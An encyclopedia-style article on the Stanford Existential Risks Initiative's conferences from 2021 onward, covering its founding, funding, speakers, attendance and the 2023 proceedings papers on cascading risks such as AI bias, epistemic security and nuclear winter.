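# The Stanford Existential Risks Conference

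## The Stanford initiative behind the conferences

The Stanford Existential Risks Conference is a series of meetings about threats to humanity's survival, including nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a collaboration of faculty and students at Stanford University, held the first meeting in April 2021. Since 2025 SERI has held a one-day symposium on the same subjects.

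| Date | Meeting | Format |
|---|---|---|
| 17–18 April 2021 | Stanford Existential Risks Conference | Virtual |
| 26–27 February 2022 | Stanford Existential Risks Conference | Virtual |
| 20–22 April 2023 | Third annual Stanford Existential Risks Conference | Hybrid (in person and online) |
| 2024, day unknown | SERI Conference | Unknown |
| 4 April 2025 | SERI Symposium | In person, with a live stream |
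| 3 April 2026 | SERI Symposium | In person and online |

There is very little public information about the 2024 conference. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's web page *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference* has a heading but no date, format or papers.

### Terms

Gilgallon (2021) defines an existential risk roughly as an event that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically limit its potential. The definition appears in the *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on such risks. The broader category of global catastrophic risk covers any severe worldwide harm, including harm from which humanity would recover.

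SERI did not distinguish global catastrophic risks from existential risks. Its stated goal at launch was to prevent global catastrophic risks, which *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (The Stanford Daily, 2020) described as risks that could destroy civilisation or drive humanity extinct. That is close to the definition of an existential risk. Stephen Luby, one of the two professors who led SERI, used a similar threshold. He told the newspaper that the worst cases short of extinction were those in which humanity lost its science and art with no hope of recovery. COVID-19, then in its first spring, fell well below that threshold, and Luby's course on extinction did not treat it as a global catastrophic risk.

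Many of the students involved came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out what helps others most and act on it, often through career choice. People in the movement often worry about extinction because of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. On that view, a catastrophe that ended humanity would be far worse than one that killed most people alive, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing. AI is considered one of the dangers largely because of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

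### From a course to an initiative

SERI began with an email from Luby, a professor of medicine and an epidemiologist who had worked at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Luby asked Paul Edwards, whom he had never met, to teach a course on preventing human extinction. Stanford had just hired Edwards, who was still living in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Edwards had worked on climate change for 30 years, and before that had mainly studied the role of computers in nuclear war. He agreed at once to teach the course.

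They began developing the course in 2018 and first taught it in spring 2019 as "Preventing Human Extinction". In its second year it had about 100 students. It covered nuclear war, climate change, uncontrollable AI, and natural or artificial plague.

The interest in the course surprised Luby, and outsiders noticed it. Luby told The Stanford Daily that someone from the effective altruism movement got in touch, as did Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with a programme on global catastrophic risks. They discussed how to build the skills of students who wanted to take such risks seriously. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* records the first result, a $250,000 grant in December 2019. Luby and Edwards planned to use it to add student research and a speaker series to their teaching. SERI launched publicly on 15 May 2020.

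SERI is based at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), a policy research centre within the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. Edwards and Luby were both fellows there. CISAC set up SERI with Stanford Global Health, the local effective altruism community, and the Program in Science, Technology and Society, which Edwards directed.

Sources differ on whether the initiative was founded in 2019 or 2020. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Conference*, the event page for the 2023 meeting, gives 2019. *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a recommendation to donors by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, gives 2020. Neither organisation explains its date, but CISAC probably counts from the year of the first class and first grant, and Founders Pledge from the public launch.

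SERI's place at Stanford helped with fundraising. Founders Pledge told donors that CISAC and Stanford gave SERI credibility and the ability to bring important people together, and cited the first conference's participant list as evidence. This endorsement is not very independent, though. Founders Pledge drew on research by Open Philanthropy, which was already funding SERI, and disclosed that Open Philanthropy had also made unrelated grants to Founders Pledge.

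### Professors and students

Luby and Edwards directed SERI from the faculty side. Luby held a senior post in the medical school. Edwards was a senior research scholar at CISAC without a tenured position at Stanford, and relied on grants and gifts to support the work. Founders Pledge asked donors for, among other things, $100,000 a year towards Edwards's salary and a similar sum for a postdoctoral fellow who would research existential risk and teach one or two undergraduate courses.

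The student organisers came largely from Stanford Effective Altruism, a campus group. Its president, Kuhan Jeyapragasan, helped to design SERI and led some of the work on its first summer programme. Luby thought Jeyapragasan might have made first contact on the movement's behalf, but The Stanford Daily later added a note that he had not linked the professors to Open Philanthropy's money. The campus group and the initiative still overlapped considerably. EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a topic page on the movement's main discussion site, lists Jeyapragasan's announcement of the 2021 conference and an essay from that August on lessons from running both organisations.

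SERI had 12 undergraduate affiliates by spring 2021, according to EA Funds' grant report *May 2021* (2021). Ozzie Gooen, who assessed SERI for that grant round, called it a fairly easy bet, partly because Stanford's effective altruists had done well and people close to them gave glowing reviews.

Besides running the conferences, SERI had a summer programme that paid students to do research under a mentor and also served as a route into careers. For 2020 it offered stipends of $7,500 and had money for 10 to 20 projects. SERI received scores of applications, more of them on climate change than on any other subject, but did not have the millions of dollars needed to accept them all. Researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute co-hosted a later version of the programme, which ran for 10 weeks. During the year students met in reading groups on AI safety, on biosecurity, on existential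 risk and the social sciences, and on *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. Luby and Edwards continued to teach the extinction course.

### Money

Most of SERI's known funding came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Many of the grants it recommended also appear on the website of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Smaller sums came from the Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gathers recommendations for wealthy donors, chiefly the technology entrepreneurs Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb. Much of the money went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that pays for things universities tend not to fund.

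| Date | Funder | Amount | Recipient and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $250,000 | Stanford, for Luby and Edwards's educational work |
| Second half of 2020 | Survival and Flourishing Fund process | $125,000 | SERI |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $1,500,000 over two years | SERI, for student education |
| April 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | $60,000 | SERI, through BERI, for general purposes |
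| First half of 2021 | Tallinn | $333,000 | BERI, for its collaboration with SERI |
| First half of 2021 | McCaleb | $14,000 | BERI, for its collaboration with SERI |
| May 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $210,000 | BERI, for SERI summer stipends |
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1,008,127 | BERI, for an AI alignment training programme run with SERI |
| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $400,000 | BERI, for SERI summer fellowships |
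| After January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $630,000 | SERI, for general support |
| Undated | Open Philanthropy | $9,931 | SERI, for books for conference attendees |

The two-year grant of January 2021 was the largest. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* says the professors planned to use it for student fellowships, research, career development, speakers and support for faculty. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative General Support* doesn't date the $630,000 gift, except to say that it came after the January 2021 grant.

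Sources differ slightly on when the summer funding began. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowship* dates the first stipend grant to May 2021, while Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)* refers back to support in March. The million dollars of April 2022 came as three grants, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program (2022)*. They paid for the second cohort of the Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which gives promising researchers seminars and mentors in AI alignment.

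The topic page on the EA Forum gives $125,000 as the 2020 total from the Survival and Flourishing Fund process. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* traces $56,000 of it to McCaleb. The rest presumably came from Tallinn and the fund itself, the other two funders named for that round in the fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020). The 2021 figures are recommendations, and the fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) warned that some of the grants on its list might never go through.

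Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a reprint of a Washington Post article, put Open Philanthropy's grants to Luby and Edwards for launching SERI at more than $1.5 million. That is correct as a minimum, but the two education grants in these records total $1.75 million, and the general support gift brings the total to $2.38 million. Open Philanthropy gave BERI about $1.6 million more for programmes with SERI's name on them, most of it for MATS.

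Hardly any of this funding was expressly for the conference. One Open Philanthropy grant named it, and reimbursed SERI for copies of *The Precipice* to give to attendees. Open Philanthropy lists the grant as up to $24,000 and Good Ventures lists it as $9,931; the first figure appears to be the maximum and the second the amount finally paid. The Long-Term Future Fund's $60,000 was partly for "a spring conference", along with stipends, seed grants for graduate students and future courses. This was very likely the first conference, since EA Funds dates the payout to 2 April 2021, about two weeks before it, but the report does not break down the sum. The larger grants to SERI were for education or general support. Some of that money may well have gone to conferences, but the grant records do not show what any of them cost.

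### Surviving records

The evidence about the meetings varies from year to year. For 2021 and 2022 it consists mainly of announcements and an organiser's account. An announcement is good evidence of whom the organisers had invited but weak evidence of who spoke. An organiser is better placed to know what happened, including how many people attended in 2021, but is also judging their own work. The 2022 conference is less well documented than the 2021 one, and the EA Forum's topic page has announcements for 2021 and 2023 but none for 2022. The record is much fuller for 2023, when the conference turned to academic papers. The call for papers from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), *Third Annual Stanford Existential Risks Conference, April 20-22, 2023*, offered about 80 places in person, but this was the capacity, not the attendance. The published papers, in SERI's *Intersections,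 Reinforcements, Cascades*, are direct evidence of what contributors argued, though they don't show how large the audience was or whether it agreed. Four members of SERI looked back on the talks in CISAC's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, and their choice of talks is better evidence of the organisers' interests than of how the event went. For the later symposia, SERI's notices for 2025 and CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* establish the themes and plans, but not what the speakers said on the day.

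## The virtual conferences of 2021 and 2022: announcements and an organiser's account

SERI announced its first conference in an EA Forum post on 26 March 2021 and held it online over the weekend of 17 and 18 April. It wanted to bring together academics and professionals who worked on existential and global catastrophic risks, and to introduce them to people who might join them.

Entry was free, and SERI expected the application form to take about five minutes. The organisers considered applications as they arrived and sent successful applicants a link to register. They later moved the deadline from 9 April to 12 April, five days before the opening. They particularly wanted faculty, professionals, and students who were highly motivated to pursue careers in reducing existential risk, and asked forum readers to invite friends and colleagues. They didn't give an acceptance rate, so it is hard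 to know how selective they were.

### Speakers in 2021

Some speakers gave talks, while others answered questions in informal interviews. A week before the conference, Jeyapragasan posted *What Questions Should We Ask Speakers at the Stanford Existential Risks Conference?* under the name kuhanj (2021), listing the people SERI planned to interview and asking readers to suggest questions. Everyone else on the conference website was due to give a talk. Attendees could submit questions about the talks through Swapcard, the event's online platform.

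The table shows the speakers named in the two forum posts. The website had a longer list.

| Subject | Speaker | Role at the time | Planned session |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Stuart Russell | AI researcher, author of *Human Compatible* | Talk |
| AI | Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | Talk |
| AI | Ajeya Cotra | Senior research analyst, Open Philanthropy | Interview |
| AI | Helen Toner | Director of strategy, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Interview |
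| Nuclear policy | Rose Gottemoeller | Lecturer at Stanford, former deputy secretary general of NATO | Interview |
| Philosophy | Toby Ord | Philosopher, author of *The Precipice* | Talk |
| Teaching | Hilary Greaves | Professor of philosophy, Oxford | Panel |
| Teaching | Shelly Kagan | Professor of philosophy, Yale | Panel |
| Teaching | Kevin Esvelt | Assistant professor, MIT Media Lab | Panel |
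| Teaching | Stephen Luby | Co-director of SERI | Panel |
| Philanthropy | Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of Skype and of two existential-risk organisations | Interview |
| Philanthropy | Natalie Cargill | Chief executive, Longview Philanthropy | Interview |
| Philanthropy | Paul Brest | Former president of the Hewlett Foundation | Interview |
| Careers | Habiba Islam | Adviser at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity | Interview |
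| Law | Christoph Winter | Director of the Legal Priorities Project | Interview |

More people in this group specialised in AI than in any other danger. Gottemoeller was the only specialist in nuclear policy. Esvelt and Luby both knew a good deal about biological threats, but SERI had put them on a panel about teaching longtermism. Nobody in the table was mainly a climate researcher, although SERI's summer applicants had shown interest in the subject. The longer list on the website may have been more balanced.

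Of the four AI speakers, Russell and Christiano did technical research, Cotra studied AI for a grantmaker, and Toner worked on policy. Russell was known for a standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and for *Human Compatible*, a book about how humans can keep control of advanced AI. SERI's forum posts gave no titles for the four speakers' sessions, and Jeyapragasan's later account does not describe them, so it is hard to establish what the speakers said about AI at the conference.

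The panellists on teaching had each taught a relevant course. Greaves had taught population ethics, which asks how to compare futures with different numbers of people. Kagan taught "Ethics and the Future", Esvelt taught "The Great Problems", and Luby taught the extinction course that SERI grew out of.

Two readers answered Jeyapragasan's request for questions within a day. One asked how far the field of risk management applies to existential risks and where it falls short. The other asked which obscure risks deserved more attention, and which risk was the biggest and why. Neither named a speaker to answer, though Jeyapragasan had asked them to, and neither mentioned AI.

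Several speakers had ties to SERI's funders. Cotra worked for its main known funder, and Tallinn was among the donors recommended to support its work that year. Cargill's organisation, Longview Philanthropy, advises other donors. This was partly deliberate, since SERI had promised to introduce funders to potential grantees, and employers to potential employees. It also meant the programme leaned towards people who already thought existential risk deserved more money and staff.

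After the event, Founders Pledge named Russell and Gottemoeller among the people the conference had brought together, so they very probably took part. For most of the others, the main evidence that they took part is SERI's advance publicity.

### Attendance in 2021

More than 1,000 people from over 50 countries attended the 2021 conference, according to *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (Jeyapragasan, 2021), an essay published that August. Jeyapragasan and a group of student organisers had run almost the whole event. It was much larger than SERI's other activities, such as that year's summer internship, which had 70 people. Stanford Effective Altruism had also run online introductory programmes for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, and these had reached over 500 people.

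The online format probably explains much of the turnout. When the pandemic began, Jeyapragasan and his colleagues saw a chance to open their programmes to effective altruists around the world, and the conference was one of them. Someone in another country could attend without paying for a ticket, flight or hotel. Jeyapragasan also believed in advertising aggressively, and advised other student groups to use every relevant mailing list, along with social media, posters and personal invitations.

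Jeyapragasan mentioned the attendance figure in an essay meant to show other student organisers how much they could achieve. He did not explain what counted as attending, so someone who logged in for a single talk may have counted the same as someone who stayed all weekend. He also did not break the total down into students, academics and professionals, so it is unclear which of the groups SERI had invited came in large numbers. Nor did he report the number of one-to-one meetings, which would have been a better measure of a conference built around networking.

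### Meetings and free books

SERI promoted the conference as a place to meet people as well as hear talks. Attendees could arrange one-to-one meetings and join roundtable discussions, and SERI hoped they would find collaborators, mentors, funders or employers. Jeyapragasan called it an academic conference, but SERI did not ask for papers in the 2021 and 2022 announcements, though it would ask for them in 2023. In this respect it was closer to the effective altruism movement's own conferences, where he said most people he knew tried to fill their whole schedule with meetings.

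His own experience led him to think that meetings mattered. He wrote that nearly all the most transformative moments in his involvement with effective altruism had come from reading or one-to-one conversations.

His experience at Stanford supported this. When the campus group first ran an introductory course, it put 15 to 20 people into one large weekly discussion. Only one of them became more involved afterwards, largely because of a friendship with an organiser. Jeyapragasan then switched to small groups, with two to five participants per organiser. After that, one to three participants became highly engaged organisers each quarter. This was not a controlled comparison, and the group was growing quickly for other reasons too. Still, it helps to explain why he wanted personal contact at an event for a thousand people, where no organiser could get to know everyone.

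In 2021 attendees could choose to have a free copy of Toby Ord's *The Precipice* mailed to them, and in 2022 SERI promised one to everybody it accepted. The book probably gave attendees a fuller case for worrying about AI than any single session could. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at about one in ten, far higher than his estimates for nuclear war or climate change.

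It is not clear how many copies SERI sent out. Open Philanthropy's $9,931 for books was less than $10 per person at the 2021 conference, even if none of it was spent in later years. That would hardly have paid for a book and postage for everyone, so either many people did not take up the offer or SERI had other funding.

### The 2022 conference

The second conference took place on 26 and 27 February 2022, again online and free. SERI had shortened the basic application so that it took about three minutes, and accepted applications until 22 February. It also set up a separate form for referring other people.

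The advertised topics were advanced AI, global and engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, and nuclear risks. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, two days before the conference opened, had put nuclear war in the news. SERI also planned to present existential risk as a field that people could join, with information about jobs, internships, funding and research.

The speakers named in SERI's publicity were Will MacAskill, Sam Bankman-Fried and Russell, who had also been advertised in 2021. MacAskill was a philosopher at Oxford and the author of *Doing Good Better*, a book about effective altruism. Bankman-Fried had founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Alameda Research, a trading firm. One announcement described him only as their founder, while another called him an existential-risk philanthropist and the world's richest person under 30. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022.

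The two announcements also differed on who should apply:

| | Narrower announcement | Broader announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Faculty, graduate students and professionals working in related fields | Faculty, students and professionals working in related fields or planning to |
| Places for others | People with significant familiarity with existential risks, such as undergraduates | People with significant familiarity with the subject, interest in it, or both |

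Under the narrower wording, undergraduates were admitted only as an exception and had to show that they already knew the subject well. The broader wording included students who planned to enter the field in the main audience, and even those without such plans could get in by showing enough interest. This was closer to the 2021 invitation, which had welcomed students strongly motivated to pursue careers in the field, and it suits an event meant partly for recruitment. SERI did not explain why it used both wordings, and either could have guided its decisions on applications.

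In the broader announcement, SERI also offered selected attendees more recommended connections, mentorship, resources and support than it had the year before. The form took three minutes for people who only wanted to attend, but SERI encouraged anyone who wanted this extra help to answer the questions in more detail. It did not say how many people it would select or what it would look for.

This fits what Jeyapragasan had learned from recruiting at Stanford. In *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI*, published six months before the second conference, he reported that students responded much better to messages about careers than about donations. Mentioning mentorship and help with career planning had worked best for getting sign-ups to the introductory course. He also recommended putting the most effort into people likely to become deeply involved. Offering extra help to a selected group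 was a way to do that at a large online event.

There is no public attendance figure for 2022, and there is little evidence of who spoke. The only evidence that Russell, MacAskill and Bankman-Fried did is the publicity. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, lists an online talk at the conference on 26 February, "Practical approaches to addressing global catastrophic risk", in his own record, *Conferences & Events*. GCRI's *Speaking Engagements* lists the same talk, but GCRI is Baum's own institute, so this is hardly independent evidence.

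The title doesn't show whether Baum talked about AI, but he was giving talks on it around that time. Three days earlier he had given a seminar called "Nonhuman-compatible AI" at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell had founded, and in April he spoke to Berkeley's effective altruism group on "Limits of the value alignment paradigm". Judging by the titles, Baum doubted an approach to AI safety that centres on human values. If he raised those doubts at the Stanford conference, attendees heard some disagreement about the aim of AI alignment, but a talk on practical approaches to catastrophic risk could easily have been about something else.

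## The 2023 conference and its published papers

For its third conference, on 20–22 April 2023, SERI asked for academic papers and brought people to campus. The theme was cascading risk, in which one disaster triggers or worsens others. In its call for papers, SERI gave the example of a nuclear war that causes a nuclear winter and then a famine that kills billions. It also asked whether armies, terrorists or individuals might use AI to design deadly pathogens. Authors had until 7 January to send an abstract of up to 400 words, and those accepted had until 1 April to write a paper of 3,000 to 6,000 words. SERI particularly encouraged younger scholars, from any discipline.

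### Programme and admission

The conference was to open with a welcome dinner on Thursday. Friday's talks were all on campus, and SERI planned to stream them to a remote audience who could comment and ask questions. Saturday began with remote speakers, parallel sessions and time for networking. In-person talks resumed in the afternoon and focused on future research.

The event page, Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Stanford Existential Risks Conference, April 20-22, 2023*, announced five keynote speakers:

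- Joan Rohlfing, president and chief operating officer of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit
- Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who studied past collapses of civilisation as well as climate change and new technologies
- Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, who had written about nuclear weapons and space expansion and was to speak remotely
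- Paul Edwards and Stephen Luby, SERI's faculty directors

None of the five was mainly an AI researcher, whereas the 2021 publicity had named four AI specialists. SERI expected more than 40 other speakers and panellists. It also told attendees not to expect long sessions on AI or nuclear war alone, because the talks would span subjects.

Attendance was free, but the roughly 80 places on campus were harder to get than the online ones. SERI reviewed applications as they came in, kept a waiting list, and considered rejected applicants for online places. It wanted a varied audience from inside and outside Stanford, and gave some preference to people who had worked on several existential risks. It encouraged almost everyone else to sign up online. In-person attendees got free meals but paid for their own travel and lodging, and SERI could not sponsor visas, so people from abroad were probably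 more likely to attend online.

There is no public attendance figure for either audience. If most of the speakers came to Stanford, they would have taken about half the places, leaving perhaps 40 for everyone else.

### The case for a broader field

SERI wanted the conference to broaden existential-risk studies. Its call for papers invited criticism of the field's ethical foundations, including longtermism. This was a change from 2021, when SERI had planned a panel on how to teach longtermism.

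Dan Zimmer, a SERI researcher who co-edited the proceedings, gave the fullest argument for the change. He had written his doctoral dissertation on the history of debates about human extinction, according to *Dan Zimmer*, the Futurized podcast's page about him. In CISAC's look back at the conference, he argued that a different danger had started each wave of interest in the subject. Nuclear confrontation started one in the early Cold War, and ecological damage started another in the 1980s. The current wave began in the 1990s with worries about AI among futurists and transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits. Zimmer thought critics had reason to call the resulting field narrow in its philosophy and methods.

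Zimmer's main concern was who gets to decide what people should sacrifice for humanity's survival. He said that attempts to save humankind in the 20th century had easily turned into excuses for excluding or even exterminating some groups. A small group of similar experts may also mistake the end of its own way of life for the end of the world. He wanted people with different values and methods to argue about these choices, partly to guard against groupthink.

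In a conference paper, *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yang and Sandberg (2023) reviewed research on how groups solve problems. Groups with varied knowledge and ways of thinking often did better than uniform ones, and some studies found that varied groups of non-experts could beat uniform groups of experts. But the members also needed shared goals and some shared beliefs. These findings offer some support for bringing more disciplines into the field, but less for Zimmer's hope that people who disagree about why humanity should survive will work well together.

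Kemp, one of the keynote speakers, had already made a similar case. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) called for a more diverse field that used newer methods of risk assessment and made its policy advice more democratic. Three weeks after the conference, researchers met at a workshop organised by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp's centre in Cambridge. They then published the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, in which they said the field still lacked the range of methods and perspectives it needed.

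The best argument for a narrower approach is that some work may do vastly more good than the rest. *Philosophy Against the Present*, an essay critical of longtermism, reports a calculation that if $1 billion of well-targeted spending on AI research lowered the risk from AI by 1%, each $100 could save a trillion lives, far more than the same $100 spent on malaria nets. At that rate, the $1 billion would save 10<sup>19</sup> lives, more than a billion times the number of people alive today, so nearly all would be future lives.

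This argument can hold despite large errors in its numbers. If the estimate were a million times too high, $100 would still save a million lives. The argument is more vulnerable to doubts about whether possible future people should count as much as living ones, and whether anyone should act on such speculative probabilities. It also compares AI research with malaria nets, so it doesn't show that AI research is better than work on pandemics, nuclear war or cascading risks. That conclusion also requires believing that AI is the largest danger or the easiest to reduce. Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* support the claim that AI is the largest danger, but they are one philosopher's judgement.

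In his conference paper, Philip Arthur looked for policies that both sides could support in the short term, according to *A review of global existential risks*, a summary of the proceedings in the French journal Futuribles.

### The proceedings

SERI published the proceedings on 18 September 2023. Zimmer, Edwards and Trond Arne Undheim, another SERI researcher, edited the volume, which contains 19 papers, an introduction and a conclusion. According to the call for papers, submissions would receive only light editing, so publication is not strong evidence that outside experts checked the arguments.

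| Section | Papers | Mainly about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemology, psychology and aesthetics | 6 | 1 |
| Crises in the Earth system | 3 | 0 |
| Risk intersections | 4 | 1 |
| Governance, policy infrastructure and scenarios | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 2 |

This count includes only papers whose titles name AI as their subject. Two qualify, one by David Luxton and Eleanor Watson on AI's psychological effects and one by Ondrej Bohdal and colleagues on biased AI. A looser rule might add a third, Ashok Vaseashta's paper on technologies with both civilian and military uses, because AI was prominent in the organisers' summary of it. Several others touched on AI, including Edwards's paper on climate change, which argued that AI and social media were already amplifying climate denial.

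Judging by their titles and summaries, none of the 19 papers was mainly about AI alignment. The talks may have covered a different mix of topics, because the proceedings have only 25 authors, and four of the five keynote speakers are not among them.

### Biased AI as a cause of unrest

In *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society*, Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues (2023) argued that AI could endanger civilisation without becoming highly intelligent or having goals of its own. They worried about systems already in use that treat some groups unfairly. In one investigation they cited, mortgage-approval systems were 40 to 80% more likely to reject applicants of colour than white applicants.

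They argued that such bias is dangerous because it reinforces itself. For example, a sentencing system biased against a group might recommend longer prison terms for its members. Long terms make it harder to return to normal life, so more of them would reoffend. Developers would then train the next system on those records, and it would treat the group as even more dangerous. Similar bias in hiring, lending and medicine could add to the harm, since poor health, for instance, makes it harder to get an education or a job.

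In their simple model, bias compounds like interest. Each new generation of AI multiplies it by β, so an initial level *b* becomes *b* × β<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* generations. If β is 1.1, bias nearly doubles in seven generations. If β is 1, it stays the same, and if β is below 1, it shrinks.

The argument therefore depends heavily on β staying above 1. Bohdal and colleagues thought it typically would, because earlier research had found that AI models' decisions were more biased than those in their training data. But that research compared a model with its own training data. It does not show that the model's decisions change the world, become new data and amplify the bias again at the same rate. The growth must also stop at some point, since a bank cannot reject more than 100% of a group's applicants.

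Some feedback also works in the opposite direction. *FairSense* (2025), a paper on simulating the long-term fairness of AI systems, distinguishes reinforcing loops, which push a system further off course, from balancing loops, which stabilise it. Lending could have either. If a bank applies stricter criteria to one group, the few members it accepts will probably repay more reliably than other borrowers. A model trained on those repayments could then rate the group as safer than before and relax the criteria. The sentencing example is more convincing, because a long prison term can make someone more likely to reoffend. So β probably differs between uses of AI, and may be below 1 in some.

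The step from bias to catastrophe is weaker. Bohdal and colleagues suggested that people who were treated unfairly for long enough might protest, and then turn to violence if institutions could not do without the AI systems. Combined with climate change and other pressures, this unrest could lead to civil wars, which might endanger civilisation if they broke out in many countries. They pointed to Syria, where drought may have contributed to the 2011 uprising and the long war that followed. Syria shows that several pressures together can help cause a civil war, but not that biased AI would add enough pressure to matter. Many unequal societies have also lasted a long time without civil war. The paper gives no probability for any of these steps.

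Bohdal and colleagues make a good case that AI bias can last and sometimes grow, but a poor one that this is an existential risk. Their own conclusions were fairly modest. They called for research on how bias changes over repeated rounds of training, and thought that people could avoid the worst outcomes with care. They also recommended training models on artificial data designed to be fair, and monitoring systems after release, since some biases appear only later.

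### AI's effects on minds and knowledge

Luxton and Watson considered the psychological harm AI could do. CISAC reports that Luby described three of the problems they discussed. People whose skills fall behind might be unable to find work. Influential AI systems might distort people's view of reality and manipulate their behaviour. AI might also provide experiences so stimulating that people prefer them to real life.

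All three could harm a great many people without threatening humanity's survival. Luby's remarks suggest how they might become more dangerous. He said the economy depends on trust and cooperation, and if those failed, communities could run short of food, water and energy. He did not say how much damage to mental health would cause such a failure, so this is better seen as a possible cascade than a forecast.

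Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI argued in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (2023) that catastrophic-risk researchers should prioritise "epistemic security", a society's ability to keep its shared knowledge reliable despite propaganda, polarisation and distrust of experts. Epistemic security depends on whether people can get information, whether the information around them is safe, and how well they judge it.

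Seger argued that societies need more epistemic security than before to prepare for crises and respond to them. A country could therefore become less able to cope even if its public debate stayed as good as it is today. She did not claim that societies were already in an especially bad state, or that propaganda would get much worse. Her argument does not depend on whether disinformation is increasing, which is a difficult question, but it does require evidence that the necessary level of epistemic security is rising, which may be just as hard to measure.

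*Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) later illustrated the problem with an imaginary bank run in Britain. Banking apps fail and queues form at cash machines, while false reports and deepfakes spread online. Nobody knows what started the panic, which makes it harder to stop.

Other researchers were wary of treating knowledge as a security matter. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) included Seger's earlier work in a trend towards securing more and more of life against possible threats, and warned that this thinking could lead to worldwide surveillance and policing. Their objection is a good one against controlling what people may say or read, but weaker against giving people better information or helping them judge it.

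### Deliberate destruction and nuclear winter

The historian and philosopher Émile Torres wrote about people who would destroy the world if they could. Earlier work had asked who such people were and what motivated them. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, sorted them by what they wanted to achieve:

1. To kill a large part of humanity
2. To destroy civilisation
3. To start a worldwide or apocalyptic war
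4. To cause human extinction

These goals can overlap. Shoko Asahara, who led the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, hoped to provoke a nuclear war that only a faithful few would survive, which fits the third goal but not the fourth. The distinction matters because starting a war may take only a successful provocation, while killing everyone would take far greater power.

Torres also discussed Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", the people who would be most responsible for a global catastrophe but who may not have wanted it. Torres thought researchers should study both these people and those who deliberately set out to kill on a vast scale. According to CISAC, Edwards used Kemp's phrase for the second group, which blurs the distinction.

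In *Anthropocene under dark skies*, Florian Jehn of the nonprofit Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters examined how risks interact by asking how present environmental damage would affect survivors of a nuclear war. He used planetary boundaries, a set of limits on human pressure on the Earth's climate, oceans, soils and living things. He found some cases in which staying within these limits would not help survivors.

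An all-out nuclear war could put about 150 million tonnes of soot into the air within a week, compared with 4 to 22 million tonnes a year from all sources now. The soot would block sunlight and cool the planet by up to about 9 °C. Global warming of 2.1 to 3.9 °C by 2100 would offset part of this cooling. Similarly, the excess nitrogen and phosphorus that farmers now put into the environment could help crops grow after a war, when fertiliser would be scarce.

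Jehn did not recommend more pollution. In a warmer world, farmers would have adapted their crops to the heat, and sudden cooling could still ruin those crops. Climate change might also make nuclear war more likely, and nobody had studied in detail how warming and nuclear winter would interact. Protecting biodiversity seemed safer because it would help both now and after a war.

The paper also supports the narrower approach to some extent. Changing the whole planet is an enormous task, and Jehn thought work aimed directly at existential risks was probably more cost-effective. He suggested steering existing environmental funding towards the boundaries that would matter most in a catastrophe. Studying cascades can thus help people choose between projects without implying that they should fund them all.

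In the proceedings' closing chapter, *The Emergence of a Cascading X-Risks Paradigm Steeped in Transdisciplinarity*, Undheim (2023) argued that cascading risk could become a new framework for the whole field. He accepted that it was not yet clear how to make such cascades less dangerous, and that ordinary politics might not have the tools to deal with them.

### The meetings of 2024 to 2026

SERI's page for the 2024 proceedings lists no papers, so it is impossible to tell how much of that meeting was about AI or whether students presented research.

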